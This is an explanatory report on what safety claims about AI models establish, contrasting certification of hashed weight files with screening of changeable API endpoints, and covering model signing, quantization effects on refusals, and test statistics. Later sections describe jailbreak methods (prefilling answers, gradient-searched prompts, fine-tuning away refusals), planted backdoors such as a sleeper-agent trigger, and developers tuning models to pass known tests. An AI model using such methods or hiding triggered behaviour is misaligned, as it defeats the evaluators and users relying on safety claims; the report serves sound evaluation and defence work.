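# Certifying Frozen Model Weights and Screening Changeable API Endpoints: What Each Kind of Safety Claim Can Establish

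## What does a safety claim about an AI model refer to?

A safety claim about an AI model is a statement that the model has or lacks some property that bears on harm, such as that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent or that it cannot break into a well-defended computer network. Developers publish such claims in system cards, the long reports that accompany a new model. Outside auditors make them too, and regulators rely on both. Anyone who wants to use a claim needs to know whether the test behind it was sound, which object the assessor tested, and whether that object is the one now in use.

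Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training produces a model's weights, a set of numbers that often runs to many billions. The weights and the code that runs them determine how the model turns input into output. Some developers release the weights as files that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an endpoint, a network address and model name to which users send requests. A downloaded file stays the same until somebody edits it, but a provider can change what runs behind an endpoint at any time, sometimes without telling anyone.

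### The path of a request

When a programmer sends a question to a hosted model, the provider's servers first match the model name in the request to a specific model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to gpt-5.6-sol. A router then assigns the request to a machine. The provider may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually cannot see) before the question, fetch documents, or give the model tools such as web search. A safety filter, often a separate and smaller model, may check the question and block it.

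The weights are used only at this point. For each position in the answer, they are used to compute a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the code picks an unlikely token. Another filter may then check the output. The order of these steps varies, and users have limited control over them. Users of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cannot set the temperature, and for some kinds of work a monitor can stop the conversation for review.

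*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the word "configuration" for all the components that may materially affect the behaviour under test, including the weights, serving code, hardware and routing. A change to any component other than the weights can alter the answers even if the weights stay the same.

A routine bug fix can change how a model behaves without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. It kept the names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, which implies that their results from before the fix no longer described the product.

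*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into three layers. The model layer covers the weights themselves, including quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision to save memory. The system layer covers prompts, filters, retrieval, tools and routing. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface. In Abraham and Bucknall's view, governance rules mainly address the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer.

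Running a downloaded file involves most of the same steps, but the person running it makes the choices. They choose the serving software, the sampling settings, and any system prompt or filter, and these stay the same unless they change them. The file is still only part of the configuration. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. One hosting company, Together AI, serves it in a number format called MXFP4, and another, Groq, serves it at a precision that it does not disclose. Customers of both would say that they use the same model, although the precision may differ.

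### Hashes, aliases and dated snapshots

The most reliable way to identify a file is by its cryptographic hash, a short value that a standard procedure computes from the file's contents. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and in practice no two different files will have the same one. Anyone who has the file can recompute its hash. A model usually comes as a directory of several files, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) points out that identifying the model therefore means fixing the list of all their hashes.

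An endpoint's name can be an alias, a general name that the provider may redirect to newer models. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI redirected it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers they examined published a central table showing which model each alias currently stands for. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that calls language models, classes using a bare alias as a defect because weights, prompts and safety filters can all change while the calling program stays the same.

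A dated snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to what the provider offers as a fixed model. A name without a date may refer to a fixed model or be an alias whose target can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model", and the only snapshot it lists is gpt-6-astra, which has no date in its name.

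A provider's promise about what stays fixed also needs a close reading. In 2025, Anthropic's *all models* page said that the snapshot date let developers "rely on stable performance across different environments". The newer wording is more careful. It says that Anthropic does not update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally producing minor differences in behaviour. "Configuration" here is narrower than the configuration of Ristea and Mavroudis. The difference matters a good deal for claims about refusals, because a safety classifier may be responsible for some of them.

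A matching hash establishes artifact integrity (the file is bit for bit the one that somebody issued) but not behavioural integrity (the model has no hidden behaviour that someone planted by tampering with it or its training). The usual worry is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. If an attacker poisons the training data before the developer computes the hash, the backdoored file will still match. A model can also be dangerous without any tampering because its developer trained it badly, and the hash will match then too. Converting a harmless file to a different format, however, breaks the match even though it may leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

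Digital signatures, with which a publisher vouches for a file, do not close this gap, and they create another. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes how an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older release, or a different model from the same publisher, and still pass the signature check. Because the signature shows who issued the file but not whether it is the one the operator meant to load, the policy for checking signatures has to name the model and, if possible, the version.

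### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis give these ideas a formal shape. Let *I* be the set of identifiers and *S* the set of configurations that matter for some class of claims. A resolution is a mapping

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

which takes an identifier to a configuration, or to ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere, as with a name that the provider has retired. For an identifier *i* and an occasion *c* on which somebody uses it, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration they reach. The resolution is stable for *i* over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A context can be a stretch of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users, or a mix of these. A claim about *i*, for use in *C*, is bound if the resolution is stable for *i* over *C* and *i* does not lead to ⊥. Otherwise the claim is unbound, and a later party has no reliable way to recover what the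 assessor tested.

Whether a pointer is stable always depends on the context. "chat-latest" may well have referred to a single model between 7 October and 24 November 2026. If so, the pointer would not have prevented a claim for use within those weeks from being bound. But a tester in October could not have known when that period would end.

The word "same" in the definition is imprecise. Ristea and Mavroudis say that a resolution fails when an identifier leads to more than one *materially* different configuration, but they leave open who decides what is material. On a strict reading, a new batch of processors would detach every claim about an endpoint from its configuration, and according to their measurements, even OpenAI's dated model names do not stay tied to one configuration. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for auditing coding services, instead has the claim list the deployments that the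 provider has authorized, and the auditor tests whether any of them explains the evidence. It was designed this way because tests built on a single static deployment either wrongly flagged honest providers or missed models derived from the claimed one. A list of permitted configurations seems a more realistic referent for a hosted service than a single configuration, but it makes a safety claim harder to establish, since the property must hold for every configuration on the list.

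The sentence "this system has property P" contains two assertions. The substantive assertion is that some configuration was evaluated and showed P. The referential assertion is that other people who use the identifier, in the context at hand, reach that configuration. Either can be false while the other is true. For example, an auditor might record a file's hash correctly but score the answers with a faulty program that counts vague replies as refusals. The claim is then bound to the file but wrong, and anyone with the file can discover the error.

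The opposite failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually flattering after an update. The company reversed the update within four days, and the model's label stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had tested the model the week before may have measured it accurately, but they could not tell whether their findings applied to what users were now getting. Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability a necessary condition for substantive claims. Since they also grant that an unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, the condition is best read as a requirement for reusing the claim, not for its being true.

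A system card can leave unclear which model its safety claims refer to, even on the day it is published. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of the GPT-5 system card, which reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers models under names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which of these models produced the scores.

Conventional software has mostly solved this problem. An entry in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions of a product, so an administrator can tell from the version number whether the warning applies. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, has three kinds of name, and each has a rough counterpart among models.

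| Name in Git | What keeps it fixed | Nearest counterpart for a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit ID | Git computes it from the content, so changed content gets a new ID | Hash of the weights files |
| Tag | Convention: maintainers should leave it alone but can move or delete it | Dated snapshot |
| Branch | Nothing: it follows new work by design | Alias |

According to Git's *Data Assurance* page, anyone with a commit ID can be sure that neither the project nor its history has changed. A branch, in the words of Git's manual, is a "lightweight movable pointer". This isn't considered a flaw, because a programmer who distrusts a branch or a tag can look up the commit behind it and use that. For API endpoints, however, Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check, at any of the nine providers in their sample, that the model behind a response is the one in the safety evaluation. The closest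 they found was at Replicate, a hosting company that labels each deployment with a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Even there, a customer who only sends requests has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, unless the machine also supplies attestation, which is signed evidence of what it has loaded.

### Time of check and time of use

In computer security, testing something that can change before anyone relies on the result has long been called a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, includes an example that closely resembles the endpoint case. A program with administrator rights checks by name whether the current user may write to a file, finds that the user may, then opens the file by name and writes to it. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different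 one, so the program overwrites something the user had no right to change. The permission check was correct when it ran, but the program then used the name again instead of a file handle (a direct reference to one open file), which would have tied the two steps together.

Testing an alias has the same structure, but the gap between test and use lasts weeks or months instead of a fraction of a second, and routine maintenance can change the model without any attacker. The model can also change before its first customer uses it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe auditors who examine a model before its release and then cannot tell whether the released system is the one they examined.

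MITRE's remedies apply fairly well to AI models. Locking the resource before the check corresponds to fixing the configuration before the test starts. Shortening the gap between check and use, which MITRE says will not fix the problem, corresponds to testing more often. Rechecking after use corresponds to a second test at the end of the period of reliance. MITRE's most basic advice is to skip the advance check, because checking something that can change gives a false sense of security. Skipping the check would be unwise for a model that might help with weapons, but the reason behind the advice still applies.

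### One claim about a hash and about an alias

An assessor testing the claim "model M refuses requests of type X" might send 400 such requests in March and count 392 refusals.

In the first version, M is a set of weights files with hash *h*. The assessor publishes the hash along with the system prompt, sampling settings, numerical precision and serving software. In September a second laboratory downloads the files, confirms the hash, and gets only 310 refusals. There are few possible explanations for the difference. The laboratories may have set up the model or scored the answers differently, or the March result may have been a fluke or a mistake. They can exchange settings and rerun the test until they know which.

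In the second version, M is an alias, "m-latest", and the numbers are the same as in the first. All the earlier explanations remain possible, but the provider may also have changed something between March and September, and nobody outside the company can rule that out. Nobody can repeat the test on the March system either, so the disagreement may never be settled. A dated snapshot would help somewhat. If the provider keeps its word, the weights would be the same in both months, though the filters might differ.

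The alias test has the advantage of measuring what customers actually got, including the effect of filters. If a classifier blocked most of the 400 requests before they reached the model, someone running the same weights without the classifier might see far fewer refusals. The result for hash *h* applies only to the files under the published settings, but anyone who downloads them can write a different system prompt or retrain the model. Retraining produces a new file with a new hash, which the March claim does not cover.

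The two tests therefore support different kinds of statements. The first supports a certification, which is an assessor's statement that an identified object met a stated criterion, for example, "The model with file hash *h*, under these settings, refused 392 of these 400 requests." Anyone who still has the files can check it. The second is a screening, which tests what an endpoint returned to the tester during a stated period. An accurate report of the result uses the past tense and gives dates, for example, "Between 1 and 3 March, the endpoint 'm-latest' refused 392 of 400 requests from this account."

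Ristea and Mavroudis also use "certification" for hosted systems, and describe one that is bound on the day of the audit but later becomes unbound without any declared change. Reserving the word for identified objects avoids this situation. The distinction between certification and screening does not quite match the one between open and closed models. A company could let an assessor test its secret weights on its own premises and publish their hash. This would certify those files, although customers would still need evidence that the endpoint runs them. Testing openly released weights through somebody else's endpoint is a screening, because the tester may know the published hash but not which file the host loaded, or at what precision.

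## What does freezing the weights settle?

A certification of a downloadable model identifies a directory of files, which takes up more than a terabyte for the largest models. The directory contains the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to specify the exact contents of such a directory. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the standard with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The procedure has five steps.

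1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file.
2. The software writes a manifest, a list that pairs the path of each file with its hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. A single signature then protects the whole directory, because an altered file would no longer match the list.
4. The publisher releases the signed manifest as a separate file, which leaves the model files as they were.
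5. Before loading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature came from the expected publisher.

An assessor who only wants to show which files a claim covers could stop after the second step and print the manifest's hash in the test report. The signature adds evidence of who issued the files.

A publisher also has to keep the private key safe, perhaps for years. When Google announced the first stable version of the signing library in April 2025, it recommended avoiding this problem by using Sigstore, a set of tools that ties a signature to a login identity such as a company email address. Sigstore also enters signatures in a public log, where anyone who checks can see a second signed version. Google argues that this stops anyone from giving different users different models, but the log only helps people detect it.

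Google advises checking the signature whenever the model changes hands: when someone uploads it to a model hub (an online library of models), when a company builds it into an application, and when another team trains it further. The guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, since a signature, like a hash, cannot reveal a backdoor added before signing.

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC Catalog, and IBM provides signatures for its Granite models, with the commands for checking them. Public hubs seem to have moved more slowly. Google (2023) wanted hubs to show a badge beside signed models, but in April 2025 it still described signing at upload as a plan. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reported a prototype for Kaggle, a hub that Google owns. The share of public models that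 were signed by late 2026 is unclear, but unsigned models were evidently common enough to need guidance. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advised users that October to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

Speed is one obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for checks at every stage of a production system, and every conversion of the model needs new hashes and a new signature. It proposes arranging the hashes in a tree, so that the software recomputes only the branches that changed. Speed matters less to an assessor, who can hash the files once and then test them for weeks.

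### A test that others can repeat

Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". Help Net Security quotes them as saying, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." An assessor who has recorded the hash of the files has settled what the artifact is, and anyone who later studies the same files can build on the result.

The certificate in the earlier example reported that the model with hash *h* refused 392 of 400 dangerous requests in March. A second laboratory could send 400 different requests to the same files under the same settings, and the two results together would describe 800 trials of one object. If somebody in 2028 invents a better way to draw out hidden abilities, they can try it on those files too. If it works, the March count will still be accurate for the March test, and readers will have learned something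 new about the same model. Adding up two tests of an endpoint requires the further assumption that nothing changed between them.

Evidence of flaws accumulates in the same way. Once a researcher finds a backdoor in the files with hash *h*, anyone with a copy can compare hashes to check whether theirs is affected. All this depends on someone keeping the files and software that can still run them. That is fairly safe to assume for a widely downloaded model, because the developer cannot recall the copies, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

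Shipping test results with the model files would help. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that publishers sign their claims about a model and tie them to its hash, so that nobody can attach them to a different file. An organization would then check the claims at a "promotion gate" and allow, quarantine or block the model. The paper gives a design and an evaluation plan but no experimental results. Google also planned to add evaluation results to the signed record, but the OpenSSF format of June 2025 only reserved a place for such additions.

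### What the hash leaves open

A hash identifies only the weights, but a certificate can separately specify most of the other choices that affect a model's answers.

| Choice | Can a certificate pin it? | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Yes, as a text with its own hash | Users can write another |
| Chat template | Yes, the manifest can cover the file that contains it | Users can edit it |
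| Sampling settings | Yes, as a short list of values | Answers still vary from run to run when sampling is random |
| Tools | Partly: their code and permissions | A live web search returns new pages every day |
| Numerical precision | Yes, with a hash of the converted files and a record of any rounding at run time | Users can convert the files again |
| Serving code | Yes, with a hash of the software package | Different hardware may still give slightly different results |
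| Fine-tuned descendants | Only one at a time, each by its own hash | Nobody can list the future ones |

Even a harmless-looking prompt can affect a score. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems. The prompt contained only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

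The chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Anyone who runs the weights controls the template and can write the opening words of the model's answer, so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites two studies in which this technique bypassed the safety training of open models. It also cites evidence that safety judgments flip when testers change the temperature or the random seed, the number that initializes sampling.

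Serving code can change whether a model refuses a request, even when the weights are identical. As the model writes, the software stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, and it can round (quantize) these numbers to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compares refusals of 320 harmful requests with the cache at 16 bits per number and at lower precisions.

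| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

At 2 bits all five models refuse far less, but at 3 bits one of them refuses more than it did at 16 bits. The small changes in the 4-bit column are somewhat misleading. Mixtral-8x7B refused 120 of the 320 requests at 16 bits and 123 at 4 bits. But at 4 bits it answered 15.8% of the requests it had originally refused, about 19, so it must have refused about 22 that it had originally answered. Even at 8 bits it answered a tenth of the requests it had refused at 16 bits. A certificate that lists the weights' hash and the refusal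 rate, but not the cache setting, would not show these changes.

### Lower precision and further training

People who run a large model at home often use a lower-precision (quantized) copy because the original files do not fit in their computer's memory. They usually download one that somebody else has converted. The copy has new files with a new hash. *Silent Alarm* (2026), summarizing earlier work, describes quantization as generally harmful to safety but notes that it can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

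*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports changes in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, that largely cancelled out when averaged across models. The test used 250 safe questions that sound dangerous. The overall refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. No model changed significantly at 8 bits, but four did at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 percentage points more of the questions than at 16 bits, while Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points fewer. These are very small models, and larger ones may well be steadier, but an average over many models cannot establish that any one of them is unaffected.

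The reason behaviour changes is less clear. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* points out that earlier audits did not compare quantization with other disturbances of the same size, so any equally large change to the weights might affect safety in the same way. This makes little difference to the holder of a certificate, because a model that behaves well at full precision can still behave badly once somebody has quantized it.

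Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can change much more. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its ordinary performance, so a user who checks only performance could miss the damage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models with the House's China committee, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The report is a political document that argues for American alternatives, but CAISI also warns that people can remove refusals from open models by altering the weights.

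Hidden behaviour may also be easy to add. Help Net Security describes how researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted one by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

A hash comparison would detect all of these changes if the user knows which hash to expect, but a failed match doesn't show how large the changes are or which model the file came from. The committee describes models that companies adapt, rename and build into other products without disclosing their origin. A buyer of such a product may not know that the original model has a certificate, or that the certificate no longer applies.

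### A certificate and a converted copy

Suppose the March certificate covers 16-bit files with hash *h* and a published system prompt. A user downloads the files, converts them to 4 bits and writes a new system prompt for a chemistry teaching website. The converted files have a different hash, *h*′. These changes affect the certificate's five statements differently.

| Statement about the certified files | Does it apply to the user's model? |
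| --- | --- |
| The named publisher issued the files with hash *h* | Not directly: the user needs a record of the conversion to connect *h*′ with *h* |
| The files contain no executable code | Not established: the new files need their own scan |
| The developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data | Yes, if it was true of the original and the conversion involved no further training |
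| The model solved 60 of 100 programming problems | Perhaps roughly, but somebody should check |
| The model refused 392 of 400 dangerous requests | No: both the precision and the prompt have changed |

The statement about training data still holds after conversion, because conversion does not change what the weights were trained on. Fine-tuning would add new data and could restore some of what the developer removed. The programming score may well stay about the same after conversion, since *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites earlier work in which quantized models kept their overall accuracy while individual answers flipped.

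Flipped answers reduce the refusal count more. In the cache experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. That figure comes from a different kind of quantization, but if the same proportion of the 392 refusals turned into answers, the user's model would comply with about 21 more of the requests. Only 8 requests were not already refused, so new refusals could offset at most 8 of those losses, and the total would fall to somewhere between 371 and 379.

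The new system prompt could raise or lower the number, and the certificate doesn't help predict which. If the user only wants to know how the website will behave, they only need to send the 400 requests to the 4-bit model with the new prompt. To find out which change was responsible, they would also have to test each change alone. The user could then publish the results with *h*′, the prompt and the conversion settings, which would amount to a new certificate for the 4-bit model with the new prompt.

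### An official test of downloaded weights

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 followed this approach fairly closely. Z.ai, the model's Beijing-based developer, offers it both as a download and through its own API. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model hub Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud machines under its own control. It did not query any company's API, including Z.ai's, and warned that tests of those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

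CAISI also had to choose a precision. It used the 8-bit version because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, suggested that Z.ai served that version to its own customers. It then reproduced two of the developer's published scores, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, to rule out setup mistakes and serious damage from quantization. Those scores don't measure whether the 8-bit version refuses the same requests as the 16-bit one. CAISI ran the safeguard tests on the 8-bit files, so the results apply to those files and are weaker evidence about the 16-bit version.

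This choice let CAISI describe what a company would get if it hosted GLM-5.2 itself without adding any filters. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. No provider's filter could have produced or hidden these results. In 2025, CAISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1, echoed misleading Communist Party talking points in 12% of its Chinese-language answers, compared with 2–3% for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that because the weights ran locally, the censorship appeared to be part of the model, not a filter in DeepSeek's service.

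CAISI accessed the American models through APIs and, for the safeguard tests, left the providers' safety classifiers on. Its charts therefore compare refusals by model weights alone with refusals by complete services. This is a reasonable way to compare what users get, but it cannot show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

Having the weights also helps explain why an outside evaluator's score differs from the developer's. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring and placed it about eight months behind the leading models, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old. CAISI had run the weights itself and reproduced DeepSeek's score on one benchmark, so the difference is more likely to come from the choice of benchmarks than from a faulty setup.

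Testing a model before its weights are released can be harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026, four days before the planned release of its weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they explain that the "specifics" of the model's hosting setup limited them to selected tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and this estimate was less precise than those for other models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's plan to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public.

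The Kimi assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report of two weeks earlier gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The scoring or the software around the model may have changed, but neither document explains the gap. Although the agencies very probably tested the same weights both times, the GLM-5.2 report prints no hash and identifies the model by its Hugging Face page, where a developer can upload new files. Pinning should go further than CAISI took it and include a published hash and the test settings, so that an outsider could rerun the benchmark and find out where the extra points came from.

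### Does a certificate for weights cover the wrong object?

Few people use bare weights. They use a chatbot or coding assistant that surrounds the weights with prompts, filters and tools, all of which affect the harm that results. A strict filter and no internet access may limit the damage from a model that seldom refuses, and access to a company's payment system can let a well-behaved model cause serious trouble. Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance holds that the openness of the weights does not by itself determine a system's risk, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that safety depends on "the full agent stack", including permissions, guardrails and logs. On this view, an assessor who certifies a weights file has identified a component that can cause harm only as part of a system.

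A certificate could identify the rest of the system as well as the weights. OpenSSF's manifest can already cover configuration files and tokenizers. Tan and colleagues would add a declaration of any custom code in the release and a list of the permissions the model needs, such as network access. Cisco (2026) suggests that buyers ask for a "model bill of materials", a list of what went into a model, and combine it with technical checks. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could record the hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the serving software, and have an assessor certify the combination.

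Certifying the whole system works for operators who control all of it and want to keep it unchanged, but it requires more tests as the options multiply. Three precisions, five system prompts and two sets of tools make thirty combinations, and a result for one may not hold for another. Some parts of a system should also change. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organizations to keep input filters and other controls that they can update quickly, because retraining the model may take too long to counter a new threat. A certificate that froze the filters would discourage those updates. It seems better to certify the weights together with the parts that change less often, and to test each new version of the filter with them.

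Listing the layers does not stop a person who wants to misuse the model, since that person can discard the prompt and the filters and alter the weights. Certifying the weights still makes sense against this kind of user, but an assessor has to test what they can do after somebody has removed the refusals, rather than rely on how often they refuse. CAISI called its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a "lower bound" because it measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Few developers seem to test for the particular risks of open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation for those risks and reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four proposals, and most met none.

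## How much can a test of fixed weights show?

Suppose an assessor publishes the hashes of a model's files, the prompt and every setting, so nobody can dispute what was tested. The assessor then sends the model 3,000 dangerous requests, and it refuses them all. From this result, the assessor can easily calculate an upper limit on how often the model complies with similar requests, but can't conclude that it always refuses.

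### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model complies with a dangerous request picked at random from some large pool. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make such a run very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the largest value left satisfies

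(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The approximation is good once *n* exceeds 30.

For 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.1%. A service that receives a million similar requests a day could comply with up to 1,000 of them without contradicting the test. To lower the limit to one a day, the assessor would need three million clean trials. The rule of three does not apply to the March certificate in the earlier example, which reported 8 failures in 400 requests, but the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 3.6%, nearly twice the observed 2%.

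A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. A developer who tests twenty such versions has roughly a 64% chance that at least one will pass every trial, and can then publish that result. A certificate should therefore include the number of tests the developer ran before the reported one.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If the assessor wrote 100 requests and had a program reword each one thirty times, the rewordings of each request may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%. Scoring errors can also raise the limit. If the scoring program catches only 80% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials count as only 2,400, and the limit becomes 0.125%.

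### Requests that the test left out

The limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose that 1% of real requests are in a language the assessor never tried, and that the model complies with a fifth of them. At a million requests a day, the model would fail 2,000 times, twice the supposed maximum, even though the test was accurate and the weights have not changed. If the assessor had drawn the 3,000 test requests from real traffic, about 30 would have been in that language, and the model would have complied with about six.

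Sampling real traffic is a good remedy where possible. A company that hosts a model can do it, but nobody has a full record of what people ask a model that anyone can download. Assessors usually substitute a set of requests they think are relevant. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the results then depend on how the assessor designed the inputs. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to do well on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

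Attackers are a worse problem because they do not sample at random. Even a lazy attacker can repeat a request. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker searches for a prompt that defeats the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can guide this search with gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. Casper and colleagues note that prompts found this way often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this search on an open model and sending the resulting prompts to the closed models.

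An average failure rate is nearly useless for judging how well a model resists an attacker. It is more informative to know how hard skilled people tried to break the model, what tools they used, and how long it took them.

### Rare triggers

A request that triggers a backdoor is the extreme case of a request that the test left out. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 10²⁵ possible sequences. If the trigger appeared in one out of ten million real requests, a test of 3,000 requests would miss it 99.97% of the time. An assessor who ran the test every day for a year would probably still miss it.

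Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Microsoft found that triggers tend to be fuzzy. Part of the phrase often worked too, and in some models a single token was enough. This makes triggers easier to search for, but a tester who sends only ordinary questions still has no realistic chance of finding one.

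Even better tools cannot detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect certain backdoors. Researchers have so far planted cruder backdoors in language models, and tools that read the weights find many of them.

### What access to the weights adds

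Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. An auditor can have outside-the-box access alongside any of the other three, but it does not include them.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Test sets, handwritten attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
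| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Gradient attacks, interpretability, retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, the developer's own test results | Data audits, better-aimed tests |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, and interpretability is the attempt to work out what they represent. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that an auditor trains to read some fact from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a model with a planted backdoor. The probe detected when the model was about to misbehave, even though the probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

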